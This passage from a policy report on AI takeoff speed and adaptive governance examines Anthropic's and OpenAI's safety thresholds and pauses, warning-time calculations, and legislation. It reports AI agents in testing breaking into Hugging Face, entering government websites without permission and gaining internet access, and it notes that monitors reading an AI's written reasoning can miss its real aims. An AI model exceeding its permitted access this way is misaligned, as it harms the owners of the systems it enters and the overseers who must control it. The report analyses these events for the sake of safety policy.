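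| New chemical and biological weapons | AI can replace the few hundred experts whose scarcity now limits such work | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Widely trusted systems could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, and on how staff monitor them |
| Automated research | AI could replace all its researchers at a similar cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Log and scan all AI development, run security and alignment projects, and publish reviewed reports |

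The doubling in the last row means fitting two years of progress into one. If the company normally uses three times as much computing power each year and finds methods that get three times as much out of it, its yearly gain is ninefold. At double the pace, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it sustained without that help over at least three generations of systems. The trend must also look likely to lead to still faster progress.

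The first condition for a pathway was a readable signal, and Anthropic's is hard to read. The company writes that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a system has passed a threshold. According to a security blogger's reading of its August risk report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its best task-based tests of research ability were saturated by then. METR reviewed the previous report, from February, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

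The third condition was that someone must be obliged to act. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. An outside reviewer must see the full report if a system has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

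Anthropic is not obliged to stop when it reaches a threshold. It commits to delay if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if every competitor with a comparable system can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

### Three years of rewriting

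The clearest case of a company trigger working as intended came in May 2025. Under its written rule, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to a new system, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the system had reached the threshold for helping people with basic training make weapons. The safeguards are still in use, but eight days before announcing them, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that a handful of employees capable of theft would hardly affect that danger.

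This was one of eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Several changed what the triggers measured or what they set off.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Signs that a system can survive and copy itself unaided lead to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards |
| October 2024 | Full assessments follow six months of improvements or a fourfold gain in effective computing power, instead of every three months |
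| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for each safety level before its systems reach the level below |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to stop training if it cannot be sure of safety |
| April and July 2026 | Anthropic twice redefines the automated-research threshold |

Some of these changes were probably improvements. Anthropic found, for example, that the three-month schedule made staff run tests often instead of improving them. The July change is harder to judge. Suppose the easy discoveries had run out and progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI doubled it. The overall pace would then be unchanged. Under the new wording this doesn't count as reaching the threshold, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration and a steady trend might continue. That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but Anthropic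 adopted it one week before 15 July, the date for which its next report assessed whether it had crossed the threshold.

London's flood planners moved their deadlines but kept the heights of their walls, whereas Anthropic changed the tests, the threshold values and the actions attached to them. The company publishes every change with a reason, so outsiders can see what it did, but they can't easily tell whether it has learned something or backed away from its commitments.

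According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it still found a figure above 2 plausible. METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July systems was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. Most of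 the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The interval around METR's later estimate of 1.9 ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's policy requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling but does not specify how sure it has to be. If the interval always has the same relative width, and Anthropic had to act as soon as a doubling was plausible, with the top of the interval at 2, it would act at a central estimate of about 1.4. If it had to be confident, with the bottom of the interval at 2, it would wait for about 2.5.

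Anthropic's later statements appeared in the prospectus for its public share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used them to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future systems rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

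So a trigger that the company had written in advance went off without an accident to prompt it. Acting on a forecast was also reasonable, because test scores describe finished systems built on research that is already months old, and a planner who waits for the scores will be late. But flood planners, who also act before a limit is reached, publish their projections, whereas METR lists Anthropic's forecasts for future systems among the evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic may also have been responding to METR's publication five days earlier.

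The declaration had little immediate effect. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had already planned most of the work that the policy ties to this threshold.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that staff were testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on systems meant for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It denied that the new safety measures were simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

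A written threshold probably contributed to the pause. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* also links the pause to early evidence that an unreleased system, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. The break-in and the test evidence came so close together that outsiders can't tell whether either alone would have caused the pause. Reaching the top level did not keep the system off the market. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the announcement and now rates it Critical, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute support that rating.

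In the next pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable systems from 20 September to 1 October after a research system gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). The company had also just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). During the pause OpenAI also held back a newer system, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at completing tasks and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. As OpenAI explained them, neither decision depended on a published threshold. The company said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the end of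 the pause to its own judgement.

These incidents led to new triggers. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the systems it watches, according to SmarterX. By November, training ran offline, a run stopped automatically if a system reached the internet anyway, and staff could cut off a system's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

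The new triggers are better designed than the Critical level. Each depends on a specific event, the response takes minutes, and the run stops unless someone can give a reason to continue. They can still miss a danger, because the monitors rely on an AI system's written reasoning, which does not always reveal its real aims. They also help staff decide only whether to stop a particular run, not whether to build the next system. For that larger decision, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. In September, OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

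### Should a threshold commit anyone in advance?

Sarma and colleagues doubt that policymakers should decide beforehand how to respond when AI crosses a threshold. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify, that people dispute their significance once AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They also note that policy did not change dramatically when AI systems passed professional examinations. They therefore want governments to use indicators to reassess regularly and as a shared vocabulary. For instance, a rise in the share of AI research done by AI would count as evidence in the dispute about takeoff speed, and officials would then decide what to do. The triggers they recommend in their summary fit this view, because reaching one obliges planners to revise their assumptions but not to take any particular action.

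The events of 2026 support the first two points. Anthropic admits that its automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and researchers disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. The examinations are weaker evidence, because no government had promised to do anything when an AI system passed one. They show that policy does not change automatically when AI reaches a milestone, which is also the argument for committing in advance.

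Defenders of commitments reply that, without them, competition will decide every reassessment, because the company that pauses bears the whole loss. If the best systems' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a pause delays a company by its full length, OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September left its horizon about 7 per cent shorter than that of an otherwise equal rival. After a six-month pause, the rival's horizon would be more than three times as long. Faced with such losses at each threshold, executives will usually find a reason to continue.

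Competition also led Anthropic to abandon a commitment. Under its old rule, the company would stop training if AI crossed a particular threshold, unless it could be certain the system was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained the change in February by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders consider this a broken promise, and that some now think no company's safety commitments are worth anything. GovAI thinks admitting the constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to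 weaken their own commitments.

So far companies have kept commitments to add safeguards, which let them carry on, but Anthropic dropped the commitment that might have forced it to stop. A government agency is better placed than a company to keep an expensive commitment because it does not lose customers while it waits. It could also commit to a procedure without fixing the outcome. When a signpost reached its trigger, a named official would have 30 days to decide. If the official did nothing, a temporary restriction would apply, and the official would have to publish the reasons for lifting it. This would leave room for the judgement that Sarma and colleagues want, but the agency could not avoid a decision by delaying it.

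### Companies that plan alone

Each company's framework mainly governs its own systems. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, but finds that none of the three companies explains how they would respond together when prevention fails. In a crisis, their staff would be discussing a joint response for the first time. Coordination is even harder when a danger falls into more than one category. If hackers disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems, for example, one company's plan might treat it as a cyberattack and another's as a biological threat.

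Uncertainty about where the threshold lies also discourages cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avert a simulated climate disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much would be enough. Suppose ten players need to raise £100 in total and the other nine have already given £10 each. If everyone knows the target, the tenth player's £10 prevents the disaster, so paying is worthwhile if they would lose more than £10 in it. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between £50 and £150, the same £10 reduces the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points, so paying is worthwhile only if they would lose more than £100. AI companies deciding whether to pause face the same uncertainty about the threshold, and they don't know what the others will do either.

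Anthropic's 2026 policy promises that if all competitors with highly capable systems can show they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match them and delay its own work until it has done so. But the promise depends on strong evidence about every competitor, and companies keep much of that evidence secret, as Anthropic did with METR's report. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be difficult, and OpenAI's pause that month was unilateral. Anthropic had already said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

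Mengesha proposes a public registry to fill the gap. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government bodies would each file a response to every scenario, stating the trigger, the action and the money set aside for it. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Companies might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was reached. This would combine scenario planning with adaptive triggers, because the scenarios would show where triggers were missing.

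Other fields have precedents. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for classifying accidents. But AI incidents are harder to categorize, and the health and nuclear regimes had decades to develop. Mengesha also expects resistance, because companies gain bargaining power from keeping their plans vague, and a false alarm could discredit the whole system. Nobody has tried the registry, so the case for it rests on the comparison with those fields.

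### Triggers in law

Laws could bind all the companies at once, but few contain triggers of the kind adaptive planners use. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) examined four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All of them could be changed, but none specified what information should prompt a change. For instance, the European Union can add to its list of high-risk uses of AI, but it isn't clear what it would have to learn before doing so. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules meant to cover every situation fail when something unexpected happens.

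The EU's AI Act does contain one numerical trigger. A developer faces extra duties if it trains a general-purpose system with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computation is a convenient signpost because developers can estimate it before training begins, which gives regulators more warning than a test of the finished system. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, point out that the limit will become less meaningful as methods improve. If developers get three times as much from each operation every year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years they can match a system at today's limit with a ninth of the computation, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and avoid the duties. Developers can also aim to stay just below the limit. The European Commission has the power to amend the limit, contrary to Reuel and Undheim's claim that the law has no provision for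 updating it. However, the law has no rule for when the Commission should do so, such as a yearly adjustment for improved methods.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses events instead of numbers as triggers. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Both laws mostly put duties on companies, so a government may receive a warning without having to respond. If the agency wants its emergency bill to work as an adaptive plan, it would have to give ministers a deadline too.

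## Would a warning come early enough to act on?

A deadline for ministers shortens only one of the delays between a trigger and a response. Somebody first has to notice that the signpost has reached its trigger, which takes detection time. Ministers or legislators then have to choose a response, which takes decision time, and the response needs its lead time before it has any effect. An adaptive plan works only if

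warning time > detection time + decision time + lead time

Sea level moves so slowly that London's planners can count the left-hand side in decades. The agency's signposts double every few months.

### How much warning a doubling signpost gives

Suppose a signpost doubles every d months. The number of doublings between the trigger and the danger is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so the warning time is

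W = d × log₂(danger level / trigger level)

In this example, the signpost is the time horizon, the trigger is set at 40-hour tasks, and the danger begins at 2,000-hour tasks, about a year's work for one person. Both levels are illustrative. Nobody knows at what horizon AI becomes dangerous, or whether any single horizon marks that point. Going from 40 to 2,000 hours is a 50-fold increase, or 5.64 doublings.

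| Pace of doubling | Warning time |
|---|---|
| Every 7 months | 39 months |
| Every 4 months | 23 months |
| Every 3.6 months, the recent pace | 20 months |
| Every 2 months | 11 months |
| First in 4 months, each later one a fifth shorter | 14 months |

For the last row, the formula becomes W = d(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q), where n is the number of doublings and q is the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's, here 0.8. A planner would find it hard to recognise in time that the doublings are getting shorter. The first two take 4 and 3.2 months. A planner who then assumes that the latest pace will last expects nearly 12 more months of warning, but only about seven remain.

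Errors in the danger level matter less than errors in the pace, at least while the danger level stays well above the trigger. If danger begins at 500 hours instead of 2,000, the agency loses two doublings of warning, or about seven months at the recent pace. If the doubling time is half what the agency assumed, the agency loses half its warning, whatever levels it chose.

### How long a response takes

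Detection alone can take several months. An agency that checks its signposts once a year might not notice a trigger for almost twelve months, during which a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and want several indicators tracked in real time. Outsiders also find out late because companies use their newest systems internally first.

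Detection can be slow even with inside access. Anthropic declared that it had crossed its automated-research threshold nearly four months after the date by which METR thought it might have done so. The choice of evidence can add to the delay. Anthropic had supported its February report partly with a staff survey, and METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people answer such surveys unreliably. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research. An agency that waited for full automation could miss much of the takeoff.

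Decisions take longer in legislatures than in companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress's record gives some support to the comparison. According to LawAI, an American institute that studies AI law, Representative Lori Trahan backed a bipartisan AI safety bill partly because of the hacking abilities Anthropic announced in its Mythos system. Months of negotiation with a Republican colleague produced a discussion draft, and she has since put forward a revised bill without him. As of early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on the most advanced systems.

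A law may not take effect as soon as it passes. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, entered the legislature in March 2025. It takes effect 22 months later, on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. Some of this delay is a grace period for businesses, which legislators could shorten in an emergency.

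California moved faster with SB 53, which came into force about three months after the governor signed it. However, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the state as still choosing how to implement the law a year after it passed. These laws also require relatively little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law mostly mirror existing industry practice, while the strictest proposals failed. Powers to shut down a company's system would probably take longer than the RAISE Act did.

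The strongest federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the agency took four months to detect a trigger, as in Anthropic's case, and Congress passed the bill on the day of detection, most of the measures would begin 22 months after the trigger, two months too late at the recent pace.

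### Placing the trigger

The agency can work backwards from the danger instead. If a response takes R months in all, including detection and decision, the latest safe trigger is

trigger level = danger level / 2^(R/d)

For sea defences, planners set the trigger by subtracting the rise they expect during construction from the danger level. For a quantity that keeps doubling, they divide the danger level by the expected growth instead, so a long response makes the trigger much lower. The table keeps the assumed danger level of 2,000 hours.

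| Doubling time | Trigger for an 18-month response | Trigger for a 6-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 336 hours | 1,104 hours |
| 4 months | 88 hours | 707 hours |
| 3.6 months | 63 hours | 630 hours |
| 2 months | 4 hours | 250 hours |

With an 18-month response and a doubling time of four months, the trigger would need to be set near 88 hours. The best systems reached about 40 hours in November 2026, so they would reach the trigger in less than five months. If the doubling time then fell to two months, the remaining 4.5 doublings would take only nine months, half the time needed for the response.

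The agency could guard against that by using the fastest pace it considers plausible, as planners do for sea level. If that pace is a doubling every two months, the trigger is 4 hours, a level AI had already passed by early 2026. The agency would then have to begin the 18-month response at once, though a trigger would still be useful for any response it could complete within six months. A lower trigger also raises the risk of a false alarm, because it goes off earlier, when the evidence that the harm is coming is weaker.

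### The case for a fast takeoff

How short the doubling time could become depends mainly on whether AI that does AI research sets off a feedback loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that it could, because better systems would add to the research workforce, which would then build still better systems. Software allows quick feedback because a company can put an improved system to work almost immediately, whereas new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

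They estimate the size of this workforce from computing power. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process, in a day. In one set of research tasks, systems used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. By comparison, leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than present ones.

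Twenty million researchers would get in each other's way, and the easiest discoveries would soon run out. Chan and colleagues allow for both effects with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, c is a constant, λ measures how much additional research labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Because AI does all the research in this model, better software means more labour. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before.

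Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore takes about 76 per cent (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The time horizon might follow a similar pattern. If its next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 76 per cent as long as the one before, the agency's warning time would be about 12 months.

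The inputs to this model are weak. The underlying study estimated research labour from the number of people who published papers. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for the ratio of λ to β includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down after full automation. The estimates may credit software with gains that came from hardware, because computing power was growing quickly in the years the data cover. They may also credit software with too little, because they leave out most improvements made after a system's main training. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all of this and still think the evidence justifies urgent preparation. That seems reasonable, since a plan has to allow for a fast takeoff even if it is only fairly likely.

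### What could slow it down

Work that AI cannot do is one limit on how much it can speed up research. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the time-horizon measure at METR, considers a case in which coding cannot substitute for any other part of research. He calculates that if the other parts took half of a researcher's time before AI, even infinitely fast coding could at most double total output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

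If AI makes a share s of the work instant, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its earlier level. That limit is 2 times when AI does half the work, 5 times at 80 per cent and 20 times at 95 per cent. The remaining work can therefore keep progress close to normal for a long time, until AI takes over the last few tasks and progress speeds up quickly. An agency that monitored only the pace of progress would see little change until late, but the share of tasks that AI completes would rise sooner. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

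Computing power may be a stronger brake. Researchers need it to test ideas, and Chan and colleagues cite work suggesting that software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether experiments have to grow that way. Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some large runs.

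Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, generalises this last point. Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, but a system has to exist before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, which may be months for AI. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a speaker 30 metres apart, where the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them.

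In many economic models, AI capability becomes infinite by a fixed date, which cannot happen if the generation time has a minimum. Capability can still grow faster than any exponential, and Ord considers this the default if the self-improvement loop takes hold. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said that self-improvement would probably not lead to an intelligence explosion, though he found it credible that it might. Four months later, METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

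A minimum generation time does not guarantee planners much warning. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply the time horizon by 2, 4 and 16. A 40-hour horizon becomes 80 hours, then 320, then 5,120. It passes the assumed danger level after nine months, and the agency gets only two readings in between. Ord similarly worries that large jumps between systems would give society no chance to learn from moderately powerful ones.

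Physical experiments also limit the speed of a takeoff. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates a superintelligent researcher and an ordinary one who both look for a solution by testing hypotheses. When three-quarters of the information is noise, the superintelligent one is 7.5 times as fast but still needs 13 steps. It needs 12 in an easier version of the task, so its advantage grows only because the ordinary researcher wastes more time on dead ends. If each step were a week-long laboratory test, the superintelligent researcher would still take three months. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff through new physical technology therefore has to explain how the tests could finish quickly, as well as how the AI would choose them well.

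This argument applies much more to new weapons and materials than to software. Hacking needs no laboratory, and an AI system can test changes to its own code in minutes. Slow adoption also gives only partial protection. Businesses may take decades to reorganise around AI, as factories did with electricity, which would delay its effects on jobs and growth. But OpenAI staff were testing the agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so the danger did not depend on customers adopting them.

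Fast research would also shorten some response times but not others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI, although organisations may still be slow to install the fixes. The agency therefore cannot use one lead time for every danger.

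### What the speed means for an adaptive plan

If takeoff lasts a decade, the agency can check its signposts every year and ask for new laws when one reaches its trigger. Extrapolating the recent trend will usually give it enough warning to prepare.

If takeoff lasts one or two years, the agency has much less time to act and can use only the powers it already has or can bring into force within a few months. It should also treat the warning time estimated from an extrapolated doubling time as the longest it is likely to get, because any acceleration would shorten it.

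If takeoff lasted only a few months, the danger could arrive before the agency finished interpreting the first reading. Only measures already in place would help, such as trained testers, isolated computers for dangerous tests and automatic stops like those OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in. Scenario exercises would be most useful beforehand, because officials would have no time then to work out who should call whom.

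MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would then face a rapid succession of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, rights for digital minds and resources in space. If a century of progress took ten years, an 18-month wait for a law would span as much progress as 15 years at the old pace.

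### Ways to gain time

Passing a law in advance removes most of the decision time from an emergency response. In a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that this authority would take effect almost as soon as the law passed. If similar standby powers cut the agency's total response time from 18 months to six, then at the recent pace the trigger could rise from 63 hours to 630, and the evidence of danger would be much stronger by the time ministers acted.

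A government could misuse dormant powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours, a risk that Chan and colleagues raise themselves. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring a court or an independent panel to confirm that the trigger has been met, though each confirmation delays the decision. The legislature would also have to renew the powers regularly, because they would become outdated.

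Evaluators inside companies shorten the time needed to detect warning signs. Chan and colleagues suggest embedding auditors, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants. They also suggest requiring companies to report standard indicators, including the share of research contributions AI makes and how spending is divided between staff, experiments and AI labour. Existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover this internal use of AI in research or do not specify the indicators. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators in the companies to test systems even before internal use, while the two rival bills rely on independent organisations. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

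If a company uses a new system internally for three months before releasing it, evaluators with inside access gain those three months, which is almost a full doubling at the recent pace. They also see how much work is automated, which can change before the pace of progress does. Companies have little reason to offer this access voluntarily. Sarma and colleagues expect them to fear that sharing such measurements would help rivals or attract regulation. Evaluators also need the authority to report what they find, which METR did not fully have at Anthropic.

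The third way is to slow development. A three-month pause adds three months of warning. A limit on the pace can add more, because warning time is proportional to the doubling time. Holding the horizon to one doubling every seven months would extend the illustrative warning from 20 months to 39. Ord lists speed limits and enforced pauses among the possible restrictions on AI that improves itself. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.

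Regulators could enforce a limit on inputs more easily than a limit on capability, because they can count chips but cannot measure capability precisely. But a cap on the computing power used for training would do little against a takeoff driven by better software unless it also covered the computers used to run experiments and AI systems that do research. A limit on capability would avoid this gap, but METR's intervals have been so wide that a company could be well over the limit before anyone could prove it.

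Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI, including medical ones, and a limit in one country may only give another the lead. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to verify an international agreement before they need one. Verification takes time to set up, so inspectors could not begin counting chips in foreign data centres on the day a trigger was reached.

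## Should the plan rest on probabilities?

Standby powers, inspectors inside companies and limits on the pace of AI have immediate drawbacks, and they are useful mostly if transformative AI arrives soon. The agency could compare such options by their average results, weighted by stated probabilities, or it could look for a robust plan. The two approaches often lead to the same plan, in which case the agency doesn't need to choose between them.

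### One decision, scored two ways

Suppose the agency compares three plans. It could rush, immediately passing the emergency powers and hiring everyone needed to use them. It could wait for better evidence. Or it could follow a staged plan, training testers now and passing powers that stay dormant until a trigger is met. Its officials score each plan for early, middle and late arrival as the harm it prevents minus its costs. The scores here are illustrative.

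| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Average at odds of 30/40/30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 80 | 50 | 30 | 53 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 90 | 51 | 80 |
| Staged | 60 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 20 |

The expected value is the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities. For rushing, it is 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 53. Calculating regret doesn't require probabilities. If AI arrives early, waiting scores 0 and the best plan scores 80, so the regret of waiting is 80.

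The staged plan ranks first on both average and regret, although it is the best plan only if transformative AI arrives neither early nor late. Changing the probabilities changes the averages but not the regrets.

| Odds of early/middle/late arrival | Rush | Wait | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/40/30 | 53 | 51 | 65 |
| 80/15/5, for someone convinced by the shortest forecasts | 73 | 14 | 61 |
| 5/15/80, for someone who expects AI to take decades | 36 | 81 | 69 |
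| 20/30/50, roughly Ord's | 46 | 63 | 67 |

In the last row, "early" means arrival within five years and "late" means arrival after 2038, Ord's median date. Ord thinks early arrival has about a one in five chance.

The staged plan depends on a warning that comes early enough to act on. If the warning comes late, the plan's score for early arrival might fall from 60 to 10. Its largest regret would then be 70, compared with 60 for rushing, the lowest of the three plans. At odds of 30/40/30, the plans score about the same, with 53 for rushing, 51 for waiting and 50 for the staged plan. At Ord's odds, waiting scores 63, the staged plan 57 and rushing 46. So if the warning comes late, an agency that trusts Ord's odds should wait, and one that minimises its largest regret should rush.

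### The case for stating the odds

Climate scientists debated this question about 25 years ago. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. IPCC (2007) summarises his side's reasoning that if experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably assign their own, without the techniques that experts use to control well-known biases.

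The case for using probabilities starts from the premise that every decision is a bet. An agency that waits is acting as if early arrival of transformative AI were unlikely or not very harmful, even if nobody has written down a probability. Writing it down lets other officials challenge it. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, reaches the same conclusion about climate policy. He concedes that the evidence does not settle the odds, but tells policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values".

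Ord adds that forecasts should spread probability over a wide range of dates, and that such forecasts are still very useful to planners. His Forethought essay uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who has since moved his dates earlier. Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later still. By his estimate, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65 per cent chance of planning for the wrong one.

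Ord also uses his odds to judge slow projects. He reckons that a book takes about five years to have any real influence. With a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, the project keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had, and may still be the best thing its author could do. The same calculation applies to emergency powers that take five years to set up and are worthless once transformative AI has arrived. On Ord's odds they also keep about 80 per cent of their value, but for someone who puts early arrival at 80 per cent, they keep only 20 per cent. An agency that refuses to name any odds can't tell whether the powers would keep most of their value or little of it.

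Ignoring odds can also lead to absurd choices. In the late-warning version of the table, an agency that minimises its largest regret would rush even if early arrival had a 1 per cent chance and late arrival 90 per cent. Rushing would then score 32 on average and waiting 86. Few people would defend that choice, so the question is how far planners can rely on rough odds.

### The case against building on them

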